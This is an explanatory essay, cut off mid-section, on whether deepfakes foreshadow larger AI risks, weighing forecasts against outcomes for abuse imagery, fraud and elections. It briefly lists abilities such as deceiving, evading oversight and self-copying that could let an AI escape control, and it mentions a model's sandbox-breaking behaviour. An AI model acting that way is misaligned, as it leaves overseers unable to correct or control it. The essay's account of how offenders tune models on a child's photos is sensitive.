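# Synthetic Media and the Risks of Advanced AI

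## What does it mean to call deepfakes a precursor to larger AI risks?

Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text that a machine-learning system has produced or altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that convincingly shows a real person saying or doing something they never said or did. Since 2017, people have used deepfakes to put women into pornography without their consent, to impersonate executives and relatives in frauds, and to show Ukraine's president announcing a surrender that never happened.

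Over the same years, people have also grown more worried that far more capable AI systems could help somebody build a biological weapon or escape human control. Some researchers and campaigners call deepfakes a precursor of these dangers, or a rehearsal for them. Others think the two problems share little beyond the technology. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "precursor", which covers at least six claims that need different evidence.

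Generative AI means systems that learn patterns from data and produce new text, images, sound, video or code. Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose systems now in use and the more capable ones expected to follow. A hosted model runs only on its provider's servers, where the provider can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify, and nobody can recall it after release. A safeguard is any measure that makes a model harder to misuse, such as filtering its training data, training it to refuse requests or monitoring its use.

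Misuse means that a person deliberately uses AI to do harm. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system, which can happen even without anyone intending harm. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths or lasting damage to a whole society. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sets the threshold at harm that reaches about a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, and reserves "existential" for harm from which humanity never recovers. No deepfake has caused harm close to either scale, so anyone who calls deepfakes a precursor needs to explain what would connect a faked video to a disaster.

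*Generative Propaganda* (2025) lists four meanings of "deepfake" among journalists and researchers: non-consensual images of people, any believable AI depiction of people or events, any use of AI to represent people, and everything that generative AI makes. Trackers that use the broader meanings count consensual and harmless clips along with abusive ones, so a rising total may be little evidence that abuse is increasing.

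### From face-swaps to general-purpose models

People faked photographs long before AI. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) recounts that skilled Photoshop users could already stitch one person's face onto another's body. The World Economic Forum (2023) credits the generative adversarial network, invented in 2014, with fuelling deepfakes. In such a network, one neural network produces images while a second tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other.

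The name "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who went by it and who, in late 2017, posted pornographic videos with actresses' faces swapped in. Typical face-swapping software of the time trained one network to compress pictures of two people into a shared code for pose and expression, and two more networks, one per person, to rebuild each face from that code. To make a swap, the software compressed footage of the first person and rebuilt it with the second person's network, which produced the second person's face with the first person's expressions. This took many pictures of the target and some patience.

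OpenAI's DALL-E 2, released in April 2022, produced nearly photorealistic pictures from a typed description. It is a diffusion model, which learns in training to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the text. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers, while Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with open weights that August. In September, a technique named DreamBooth let users teach such a model a particular face from three to five photographs. Kamachee and colleagues point out that this widened the pool of possible targets from celebrities to almost anyone with a few pictures online.

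By 2025, video generators such as OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo could make clips that viewers sometimes struggled to tell from real footage. OpenAI has since closed Sora, according to Digital Camera World's *Nano Banana went viral*, and Google has moved on to Gemini Omni, which makes short clips with sound from photos, video, text or a mix of them. Users can also supply their own voice and get an avatar that looks and sounds like them, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini Omni can generate 'anything from any input,' starting with video*. Clips could last up to ten seconds at the launch in May 2026. By November they could last up to fifteen and the price was 30 per cent lower, according to Nangia's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026).

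The rest of the product line has changed at least as much. Google DeepMind's *Gemini* page lists Gemini models that make images, hold spoken conversations, produce video and run agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In November 2026 Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, a model for long coding and research jobs, and previewed a feature that creates a team of agents from a single prompt. International Business Times' *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon, Its 'Strongest Model' Yet* reports a demonstration in which such a team built an interactive 3D exhibition about the Eiffel Tower from old photographs and engineering drawings.

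### What a realistic picture implies about other abilities

Fake video and autonomous coding use much of the same technology. Most leading general-purpose models use the transformer, a neural-network design that weighs which parts of the input matter most, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* describes Google's video generator as a transformer too, one that takes in text, images, audio and video. Google trained it on its Tensor Processing Units, chips built for the heavy computation that language models require. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni* page advertises the model as combining Gemini's "ability to reason" with "the ability to create".

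The ability to fake a face does not show that a system is close to more dangerous abilities. The 2017 software could only swap faces, and an image generator cannot plan a break-in or run a laboratory, however realistic its lighting. Bengio and colleagues list abilities that would affect whether an AI system could escape control: acting autonomously, deceiving, inferring what people believe, using information about its own situation (for example, that it is being tested), evading oversight, persuading, and copying itself. Picture quality is not on the list, though a convincing face or voice could help a system deceive and persuade.

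The realism of AI-generated images is weak evidence of AI's other abilities, because more computing power and better training methods tend to improve both. But the two have improved at different times. Images were close to photographic in 2022. At the end of 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that coding agents could reliably finish only some tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour. By July 2026, a UN scientific panel expected agents to soon manage tasks lasting days or weeks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. Image quality could hardly have tracked that progress, because a fake that already passes for a photograph has little room to become more realistic.

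Developers also measure these abilities separately. In late October 2026 Google announced Carbon together with Genie 4, which generates explorable virtual worlds with sound, but the two models needed different tests and safeguards. Mint's *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon and Genie 4 AI models* reports that Carbon went first to selected cybersecurity experts. Google published Carbon's scores for detecting software flaws (88.2 per cent on one benchmark) and for exploiting them (54.8 per cent on another). Genie 4 went to trusted testers, with a watermark in its output so that people can detect it.

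### Where the risk surveys put deepfakes

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories. Malicious use includes criminal use of fake content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable behaviour and loss of control. Systemic risks come from wide deployment across society, and the report covers two of them, disruption of labour markets and damage to people's autonomy. Fake content comes first on the contents page, but the scheme does not describe people moving from voice-clone fraud to pathogens. The first edition (2025) listed the same four kinds of malicious use side by side.

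Bengio and colleagues warn that their risk categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and they connect some of them. They write that manipulative AI content could erode public trust in information and, in a loss-of-control scenario, help an AI system evade oversight. They also stress that the evidence is uneven, with robust evidence for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity, but only modelling, laboratory studies and theory for risks from future capabilities. This partly explains the appeal of calling deepfakes a precursor, since people worried about AI harms that lack a track record want to draw on the documented harms of deepfakes.

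Other surveys classify deepfakes differently. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) has one heading for misuse and crime and another, information integrity, for deepfakes and false narratives, because these mainly damage public debate and trust. Grey and Segerie divide risks by cause into misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human intentions) and systemic risks. Their misuse chapter covers biological, cyber and autonomous weapons and attacks on AI systems, while the flood of AI-generated content appears under systemic risks as "epistemic erosion". The same technology harms a girl whose classmates fake nude pictures of her and a public that no longer believes video footage, and it is hard to fit both harms into one category. The UN panel also separates the subjects. The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*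 lists the wider circulation of deepfake sexual abuse and the lack of reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems as distinct findings.

### Six claims in one word

A precursor can be an ingredient that becomes part of the final product, as in chemistry, or only a sign that something is coming. Writers on AI seldom specify which they mean. The forum post *Drifting into failure or directing towards success* treats deepfakes as part of a "creeping crisis", the kind that "precursor events" foreshadow, which suggests they are a sign. But the same passage also describes them as a threat to democratic government, which would make them a cause. Calling deepfakes a precursor can involve six separate claims, any of which can be false while the others are true.

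1. Deepfakes test forecasts of misuse. People predicted harm from fake media years ago, for instance in the 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, so what happened next is a check on how good such predictions are. In the forum thread *Where are all the deepfakes*, one contributor argues that people overhyped the danger because society already had reasonable defences against fake images, and doubts that the same holds for many other kinds of misuse, such as biological weapons. If that is right, a failed forecast about deepfakes says little about pathogens. The evidence to look for is dated predictions, specific enough to be wrong, next to measured outcomes, plus a reason why an error in one field should repeat itself in another. Measured outcomes are scarce: Bengio and colleagues found only limited systematic data on how common or severe the harms are.

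2. Deepfakes lead offenders on to worse. A fraudster might clone an executive's voice to obtain a bank transfer, use the same trick to talk a system administrator out of login credentials, and go from there to breaking into networks with AI-written code. Bengio and colleagues describe criminals using impersonation for both the transfer and the credentials. Whether the same people then move on is another matter, and finding a gang that does all of it would not settle the question, since busy criminals try many tools. Case records would have to follow offenders over time and compare them with similar offenders who never touched synthetic media.

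3. Deepfakes test safeguards. OpenAI filtered DALL-E 2's training data, blocked explicit prompts and celebrity names, and screened the pictures that came out. Researchers still got some sexual images from it, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no successful large-scale use of it for non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of a real person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. Open-weight models with weaker protection became the usual tools for that. The useful comparison is between models of similar ability whose developers protected and released them differently. Then somebody has to try the same safeguards on hacking or biology, where the analogy may break: an abusive image does harm as soon as it circulates, while instructions for a weapon still leave the user to find materials and skill.

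4. Deepfakes supply a means of harmful manipulation, that is, of influencing people's beliefs or behaviour by deception or hidden means, to their cost. The manipulator could be a person or, in loss-of-control scenarios, an AI system. Among the experiments that Bengio and colleagues collect is one with 1,242 participants, in which talking with an AI system shifted beliefs about the answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points, against 9 for talking with a human. It tested conversation, though, and a fake face or voice may add a lot to that or nothing. What would count is a change in behaviour outside the laboratory, larger than ordinary lies and edited footage would have produced. The usual name for that surplus is marginal risk, the harm a tool adds beyond what existing tools already make possible.

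5. Deepfakes erode trust that societies need. *The deepfake blindspot in AI governance* (2025) tells of a doctor whose likeness someone used to give fabricated health advice, in a clip convincing enough to mislead thousands; when the doctor tried to contact its creator, the creator blocked him. The article calls deepfakes "a systemic risk multiplier". Two further ideas give the claim its reach. The liar's dividend is the advantage a dishonest person gains when real evidence can pass for fake, and accumulative risk is the idea that many smaller AI harms could together weaken a society until it collapses. Surveys in which people worry about deepfakes would not establish any of this. Measurements of trust over several years, in countries with more and less exposure, would help, provided that somebody also showed courts, elections or health agencies working worse as a result.

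6. Deepfakes prepare law and public opinion for advanced AI. At Davos, Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, argued for rules on the whole supply chain of deepfakes and, in the same breath, for a moratorium on advanced AI experiments, according to The Digital Speaker's *Time is Running Out*. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) cites fake videos of celebrities in support of a narrower point: developers who modify other companies' models can add risk, so policymakers should explore rules for them. The best evidence would be a legal duty or an agency that lawmakers created for deepfakes and later extended to advanced AI. Polls could help if they showed the same people first alarmed by fakes and afterwards in favour of wider rules. Laws on both subjects that merely appear in the same few years prove very little, since the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 could have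 prompted both.

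## Did the harms predicted for deepfakes arrive?

Researchers began publishing predictions about deepfakes a few months after the technology appeared. Four works from 2018 to 2020 are specific enough to compare with what happened. The comparison is rough, because their predictions cover different lengths of time and mostly describe kinds of harm without quantifying them.

### What the forecasters expected

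*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) covered only technology that already existed, at least as a demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years, so by around early 2023. Its main argument was that AI could reduce the labour needed for attacks. To write a convincing phishing email to a particular person, a criminal has to research that person's friends, job and interests, so only valuable targets are worth the effort. If software does the research and the writing, the same criminal can target almost everybody.

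They also expected cloned voices, realistic videos of state leaders making inflammatory remarks, and chatbots that win a victim's trust in long conversations and might one day "masquerade visually as another person in a video chat". They added that these scenarios were not definitive forecasts and that some might never happen. Face-swapped pornography spread on Reddit while they were still writing. They took it as an early sign that people would stop believing what they see, but did not discuss in that passage how the videos affected the women in them.

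In *Deep Fakes*, the law professors Chesney and Citron (2018) expected most victims of fake sex videos to be female, because most victims of cyberstalking and of the sharing of real intimate pictures without consent already were. They also foresaw blackmail with invented footage, ransom demands for kidnappings that never took place, and sabotage of job applicants and companies. They thought the technology would spread whatever anyone did to contain it. A government can restrict plutonium because it is scarce and physical, whereas a deepfake mostly requires knowledge, which researchers were publishing. They made a bolder prediction about elections, writing that well-timed fakes "are bound to tip an outcome sooner or later", but they gave no date, so an election that fakes didn't tip cannot refute it.

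In February 2019, 31 people from universities, companies, the police, defence and government spent two days at University College London rating crimes that AI might make possible over the next 15 years. Greatrix (2020), in *AI enabled future crime*, reported that they ranked fake audio and video as the biggest threat on a list of 20. According to Help Net Security's *Ways AI could be used to facilitate crime over the next 15 years*, this was because fakes would be hard to detect and stop and would serve many purposes, from discrediting a politician to impersonating a couple's child on a video call.

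The ranking is coarser than that summary suggests. Participants rated each crime on harm, criminal profit, ease of committing it and difficulty of prevention. The organisers added harm to profit, added ease to difficulty of prevention, and took the lower of the two sums, so only crimes that were both damaging and likely scored high. They then sorted the crimes into columns. *AI-enabled future crime*, the journal article by Caldwell and colleagues, describes crimes in the same column as "of comparable concern". The six highest-rated crimes included both deepfakes and terrorist attacks with driverless vehicles. The workshop therefore placed deepfakes in a leading group rather than in first place.

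Bateman (2020) was the most cautious of the four forecasters. His paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, was titled *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System*. It followed a discussion among more than thirty experts, who disagreed sharply about the size of the danger. Bateman wrote ten scenarios, including payment fraud, extortion, bank runs and a sudden market crash, and compared each with how criminals already did the same thing. He judged the threat low at the time, and expected harm to individuals and companies but no serious danger to the stability of healthy economies. He also thought many criminals would keep using older tricks, because those worked and were less trouble.

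### Sexual imagery

The forecasts were most accurate about sexual abuse. Bengio and colleagues report that in a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2 per cent, or around 350 respondents, said someone had used AI to make intimate imagery of them without their consent. Some of them will have been mistaken, and other people do not know that such images of them exist. Bengio and colleagues also report that the great majority of "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, explicitly target women.

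Chesney and Citron were also right that the tools would spread. They quote a man who in about 2018 needed some 380 photographs to make a video of a girl from his high school. According to IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), an offender can now train a small add-on to an image model on 20 to 30 pictures of a particular child, in as little as 15 minutes on an ordinary computer.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it. In 2025 its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. The charity reports this as an increase of 26,385 per cent, which is correct but a poor guide to scale because the starting number was so small. Sixty-five per cent of the AI videos fell into the most severe legal category, compared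 with 43 per cent of the other criminal videos IWF saw that year, and 97 per cent of the illegal AI images showed girls.

The 8,029 figure counts items that analysts came across and judged to be both realistic and AI-generated, and is not an estimate of how many exist. The charity says that AI material is still a small share of everything it deals with, and that its experts can sometimes recognise a picture as synthetic only because they know the child and know that the scene never happened. Some AI images of children whom nobody recognises have therefore probably been classed as not AI-generated. The direction is still clear, as IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) dates the first realistic AI videos on the dark web to 2024.

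The American figures are much larger and need more care. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, the national hotline to which US companies must report such material. Its *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI that year. HEJNU's news item *AI accelerates online child sexual exploitation as global reports surge* repeats the number without qualification next to the IWF's percentage, and a reader would naturally picture 1.5 million people making abuse images.

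Most of those reports concern something else. Amazon AI Services filed more than 1.1 million of them after detecting possible abuse material in data for training AI models, and they held no information about an offender or victim that anyone could act on. They tell us about the dirtiness of training data. In May 2026 NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page still led with 1.5 million and explained the Amazon reports beside it. By August NCMEC led with "more than 400,000" instead. The breakdown looks like this:

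| What the 2025 reports concerned | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Possible abuse material that Amazon found in training data | more than 1.1 million |
| Users who applied AI to an existing abuse file, with no text prompt included | more than 145,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to say what | more than 133,000 in May, more than 200,000 in August |
| Users who uploaded a file and wrote a prompt to try to generate abuse material | more than 30,000 |
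| Training-data finds outside the Amazon reports | more than 12,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material | more than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | more than 3,000 |

NCMEC's own figure for offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate such material is more than 182,000, the sum of the rows for 145,000, 30,000 and 7,000. That is about an eighth of the headline figure, but still well above the 67,000 AI-related reports of every kind in 2024 and the 4,700 in 2023. Better reporting by companies may explain part of the rise.

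The number of reports also differs from the number of images or children involved. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff classed more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that reported them had marked only about 11,000. NCMEC knows of more than 275 identified victims. In many of those cases the offender was someone in the child's life, and NCMEC is also following cases in which classmates used nudify apps. Chesney and Citron's example of the high-school acquaintance turned out to be typical.

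### Fraud

In 2019 criminals apparently cloned the voice of a German chief executive and persuaded a British subordinate to wire $243,000. Bateman built his payment-fraud scenario around that case and suggested that a more ambitious gang could fake a live video call. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup paid out about 200 million Hong Kong dollars, roughly 25 million US dollars, after a video conference in which the finance chief and other colleagues were deepfakes. Brundage and colleagues had described the same trick, though the Arup fraud came about a year after their five-year window ended. Bengio and colleagues note that families have lost smaller sums to callers who imitated a relative.

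The kinds of fraud that people predicted do happen, but it is much harder to say how much they add to total fraud losses. American businesses reported losing more than $1.7 billion to payment fraud by impersonation in 2019, the FBI figure that Bateman used as his baseline. The figure was about $2.7 billion for 2022 and about $2.8 billion for 2024. Neither total separates cloned voices from hacked email accounts and ordinary lying, and most of the growth came before 2023, when good voice cloning became cheap and easy to get. If deepfakes had transformed this crime by 2024, one would expect losses to have risen more sharply after 2022.

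Other sources describe a boom in AI-enabled financial fraud. *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published a week before the 2024 US election, reports a 700 per cent rise in 2023 and projects losses of up to $40 billion by 2027. It does not identify who made the count or give the starting number. A 700 per cent rise from a few cases would be compatible with a nearly flat FBI total.

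CSIS is more convincing on costs. By 2024, half an hour of custom audio in a target's voice cost less than ten dollars, and criminals had live face-swapping software. Bateman had expected many criminals to avoid deepfakes partly because someone had to plan each call and type the words during it. That reason is much weaker now than in 2020, and his forecast could still turn out to be wrong, even though the loss figures up to 2024 are consistent with it.

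Bateman's prediction about extortion has held up less well. He thought a major shift to fake blackmail material was unlikely because bluffing was already profitable. NCMEC has since seen cases in which a child refuses to send a nude picture, and the offender makes one with AI and uses it to threaten the child. It is unclear how common this is. NCMEC received an average of 137 reports a day of financial sextortion (extorting money with sexual images) in 2025, but that number covers real pictures as well as fake ones.

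The predicted market crash has hardly materialised. In May 2023 an AI-generated photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media, and US share prices dipped briefly. Ten years earlier, hackers had taken over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false sentence about explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 index lost $136 billion within three minutes and recovered in another three. The sentence did more damage than the picture, mainly because it came from a source that traders and their software trusted.

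### Elections

In 2018, Chesney and Citron were among those warning about deepfakes in elections. Journalists and officials expected them to be a problem in 2024, when a record number of countries voted. CSIS found that most of that year's elections had already involved widely shared synthetic content, such as depictions of politicians in embarrassing situations or making promises they had never made.

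Perhaps the closest match to the predicted harms came a year earlier in Turkey, where a presidential candidate withdrew after an alleged AI-generated sex tape circulated. It remains unclear whether the tape was a deepfake and whether the withdrawal changed who won.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan analyzed 78 election deepfakes from 2024, collected by the magazine *Wired*, for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They found no intent to deceive in half of them. Venezuelan journalists, for instance, had used AI presenters to protect themselves from their government. For the deceptive half, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making a similar fake without AI, by hiring an actor or an editor, would have cost a few hundred dollars at most, so a campaign that wanted to lie in this way could already afford to.

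Their sample consists of items that journalists noticed, so it would miss a voice message that circulated only in private groups. It also provides little evidence about votes. But other evidence points the same way. Bengio and colleagues report that only about 1 per cent of the content that social media platforms flag as misleading is AI-generated, and that AI companies investigating influence campaigns that used their products have found little sign that many people shared the resulting content. CSIS, which is otherwise alarmed, concedes that people who spread false stories can succeed by editing real footage or posting it with the wrong caption. Video generators have improved since 2024, so these findings may not hold for later elections.

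### Can people spot the fakes?

Brundage and colleagues wrote in 2018 that recording and authentication still had an advantage over forgery, but they expected that advantage to disappear. People relying only on their eyes and ears have since lost it.

CSIS asked nearly 1,300 North Americans aged 18 to 85 to tell real images, audio clips and videos from synthetic ones. The researchers made all the fakes with publicly available tools so that they would resemble what people see online. Participants were right 51.2 per cent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They scored 49 per cent on still images, 51 on silent video, 54 on audio and 55 on video with sound. Only about one in ten recognised the most convincing image, a portrait, as artificial. People did worse when the speech was in a language they did not know, and older participants did worse on sound.

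The score covers genuine items as well as fakes, so a result near 50 per cent means that people were also bad at recognising real recordings. This adds to the liar's dividend, because people who already doubt a real recording are easier to convince that it is fake.

Two other results are often cited. In one experiment, people mistook text from OpenAI's GPT-4o model for a human's 77 per cent of the time after a five-minute conversation. In another, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker in 80 per cent of cases. Bengio and colleagues cite both as evidence that AI content has become harder to recognise, but the tasks are too different for either number to be compared with the 51.2. In the text experiment, people judged whether their chat partner was human, and the model did not have to imitate anyone in particular. The 77 per cent would be more informative alongside the rate at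 which people recognise real humans in the same set-up. The voice experiment tested whether a clone sounded like a specific person, which is much closer to what happens in telephone fraud, so the 80 per cent is the more worrying of the two.

All of these experiments leave out the context in which people encounter fakes. Participants in the CSIS study knew that some items were synthetic, which should make them more suspicious than someone scrolling through a news feed. But they could not call the supposed speaker back or consider why a finance chief would want a secret transfer. Fraudsters also do not need perfect realism. Bateman pointed out in 2020 that victims blame a strange voice on a bad line, and that a caller can hide many flaws by creating enough panic.

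Warning labels and automatic detectors have helped only modestly. In one study, labels raised people's accuracy at identifying AI-generated videos from 10.7 to 21.6 per cent. Automatic detectors perform about 50 per cent worse on real-world deepfakes than on the collections researchers normally use to test them, according to Bengio and colleagues.

### Why nobody has a reliable total

Many victims of fraud don't report it, because people feel foolish and companies worry about their reputation. Someone whose face is in a fake sex video may be afraid that a complaint will spread it further. Others never learn that they were victims, because a call made with a good voice clone leaves no evidence that it was fake.

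Where official counts are missing, people turn to databases such as the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which draws on news reports. Its monthly number of incidents involving AI-generated content has risen steeply since 2021. Part of that rise must be real, but the count also goes up when editors become interested in the subject, and it leaves out incidents that never reach the news. Companies that sell fraud detection also publish statistics, but these cover attacks on their own customers, who are not a random sample, and the companies have a commercial reason to find an alarming trend.

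Old figures are repeated without their dates. Bengio and colleagues write in 2026 that 96 per cent of deepfake videos online are pornographic. CSIS gives the same figure "as of 2019", and Bateman attributes it to a study from that year. The figure predates text-to-image generators, cheap voice cloning and the current video models, so the share today could be higher or lower.

### Which forecasts were right, early or wrong

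The forecasts held up well for harms that require little persuasion. Sexual images of a real person harm that person even if every viewer knows they are artificial. A fraudster has to convince only one employee for the length of one call. To swing an election, a fake has to reach a great many voters, withstand scrutiny from reporters and the other side, and change the minds of voters who had mostly decided long before. Chesney and Citron treated election interference mainly as a problem of timing, but persuasion now looks like the harder part.

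On that basis they were right about sexual abuse, who would suffer it, and how fast the tools would spread. They and Bateman were also right that criminals would impersonate relatives and executives. The impostor on a video call arrived about a year early. Brundage and colleagues expected realistic fake videos of leaders, and these arrived on time, with a fake video of Ukraine's president surrendering in 2022, although it did not come close to ending the war.

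The prediction that a deepfake would decide an election was wrong about 2024, as far as anyone can show, but it is worded so that it can never be proved entirely wrong. Bateman's doubts about bank runs and market crashes have held up so far, but his doubts about extortion have not. The University College London ranking covers the period to the mid-2030s, so it can't be fully judged yet, but its choice of fake audio and video as a leading worry already looks sensible as a judgement about crime. People also quote it as a forecast of political collapse, which its participants never rated separately.

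## What does the record of deepfakes say about other forecasts of AI misuse?

In March 2025, somebody writing as Spiarrow posted *Where are all the deepfakes* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many members worry about catastrophic AI risks. Spiarrow asked why there were so few convincing political fakes when at least one government, perhaps Russia's, must be able and willing to spread them. The answer mattered beyond politics, Spiarrow argued, because many warnings about AI assume that once enough people can get a dangerous technology, some malicious or careless person will use it with bad results. If deepfakes were an exception, Spiarrow wrote, "I may be thinking about x-risks all wrong" (x-risks are existential risks).

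The record of deepfakes supports the claim that somebody will try to misuse AI, but it counts against assuming that disaster will follow. People misused deepfakes almost at once, but hardly any political fakes did great damage.

### Why political fakes did so little

Some people replied that damaging political deepfakes were rare because they were hard to make. Jonas Hallgren had spent a couple of hours trying to make a deepfake for a demonstration and found that it still required some model training. Hallgren expected much more manipulation of voters within a year or so, once short videos became easy to make. Anyone can now make a clip by typing a sentence, so if damaging political fakes stay rare, the difficulty of making them can't be the reason.

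Others in the thread pointed out that lying with pictures was already easy. Charlie Guthmann noted that edited photographs and false captions went viral long before AI. The interviewers in 80,000 Hours' *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media* raised the same objection, asking why deepfakes should cause chaos when Photoshop had not. Schick, who writes about disinformation, thought flawless video would greatly increase people's ability to deceive. But according to the same page, many people would believe an invented quotation pasted next to a photograph of Einstein. This supports the objection, because someone who can fool those people with a caption gains little from a video.

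Some early reassurances about deepfakes have not held up. Lawfare's *All's Clear for Deepfakes* reports that Keir Giles, a Russia specialist, called deepfakes the "dog that never barked" because a public that expected them would not fall for them. Tim Hwang thought that detection would improve as fakes multiplied. Neither people nor detectors have since become reliable at spotting fakes. The defences that worked were probably older ones, such as reporters who check where a clip came from and opponents with strong reasons to expose it.

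The reply most relevant to catastrophic risk came from a user called calebp, who doubted that such defences would work against many other kinds of misuse. calebp gave two reasons for treating biological weapons differently. The first was that giving a few more people the means to make such a weapon matters far more than giving a few more people the means to fake a picture. The second was that the cost of developing a weapon could fall a long way, while the cost of a convincing fake could not, since Photoshop was old and people with the skill were already fairly cheap to hire.

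### What a tool adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) had already set out a more careful version of this reasoning. It covers the marginal risk of open-weight models, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. The analyst first identifies the threat and who poses it, how much of that harm already happens, and what already limits it. The analyst then assesses what the models add and how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these six steps and found six of the studies incomplete.

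They judged the marginal risk of open models considerable for intimate imagery, even though a Telegram bot had already produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women before open models spread. Open models added to the risk because people with no editing skill could use a version that somebody else had tuned to a particular person, and because many image models ran on a phone or a laptop, where no company could monitor their use. Taking down the images and the tuned models could help.

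Marginal risk also helps explain why the forecasts about sexual deepfakes proved more accurate than those about elections. Political lies are already easy to spread without deepfakes, and existing defences apply to political deepfakes too. Most of those defences do nothing against a fake nude.

For automated searches for software flaws, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models low. They knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models this way, and they assumed that defenders would keep better tools than attackers. Later, in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), a hosted model from Anthropic rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 known flaws in a company test. Anthropic restricts access to that model, so the result doesn't overturn a judgement about open models,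 but it does undermine any idea that AI adds little to the search for flaws.

Kapoor and colleagues thought the evidence on biological misuse was insufficient. Language models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so could the internet, and two studies had found that the models gave no significant advantage over a web search. A lack of information might also not be the main obstacle to misuse.

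*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools. It adds that a comparison at release is not enough, because users may later remove a model's protections through further training.

### Counting common harms and rare ones

If a tool does help attackers a great deal, whether the rise in incidents is noticeable depends on how common the harm is. The yearly number of successes is the number of people who try multiplied by each person's chance of success. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and nobody knows the real ones for a rare attack.

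| Illustrative case | People who try each year | Chance that each succeeds | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes, older tools | 100,000 | 0.2 | 20,000 |
| Deepfakes, better tools | 100,000 | 0.8 | 80,000 |
| Rare attack, older tools | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Rare attack, better tools | 100 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

Better tools multiply successful deepfakes by four, and the 60,000 extra cases would be hard to miss even with poor statistics. They multiply successful rare attacks by ten, but that only raises the expected number from one a century to one a decade.

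Suppose five years pass without an attack. With better tools there would have been 500 attempts, each with a 0.999 chance of failing, so the chance that all of them failed is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61 per cent. With the older tools it is about 95 per cent. Five years without an attack are therefore likely in both cases, and someone who initially gave the tenfold rise a 50 per cent chance should still give it about 39 per cent. Under the higher risk, it would take about thirty years for the chance of having had no attack to fall to 5 per cent.

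In the extreme case, two theories predict everything observed so far equally well, and that evidence cannot favour one over the other, as a participant on the forum LessWrong noted in a debate about *Unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities*. Here the quiet years favour the lower risk by a factor of about 1.6, which is weak evidence.

The example leaves out severity, the other half of calebp's point. If each successful attack killed 10,000 people, the tenfold rise would add 900 expected deaths a year, even though about nine years in ten would have no attack.

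It also assumes that the number of people who try stays constant, and deepfakes suggest that this is too optimistic. Nudify apps brought in schoolchildren who would never have learned Photoshop. If better tools doubled the number of would-be attackers as well, the expected number of attacks would double again.

None of this makes a catastrophic forecast true. Years without a catastrophe can't confirm a tenfold rise in risk any more than they can refute one, and a forecaster who explains away every such year by saying "it was always going to be rare" has made the forecast untestable. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further, arguing that human extinction caused by AI is so unlike anything in the past that nobody can justify a numerical probability for it. Biological attacks have more precedent, since people attempted them long before AI. For risks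 like that, the sceptical advice in Breakthrough Journal seems more useful. It recommends examining the actual pathway to a catastrophe, because new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit. Some steps on that pathway are common enough to measure.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured such steps directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory near Boston. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the misuse filters switched off. Everyone worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the steps of making a virus. The researchers who judged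 the results did not know which group each sample came from.

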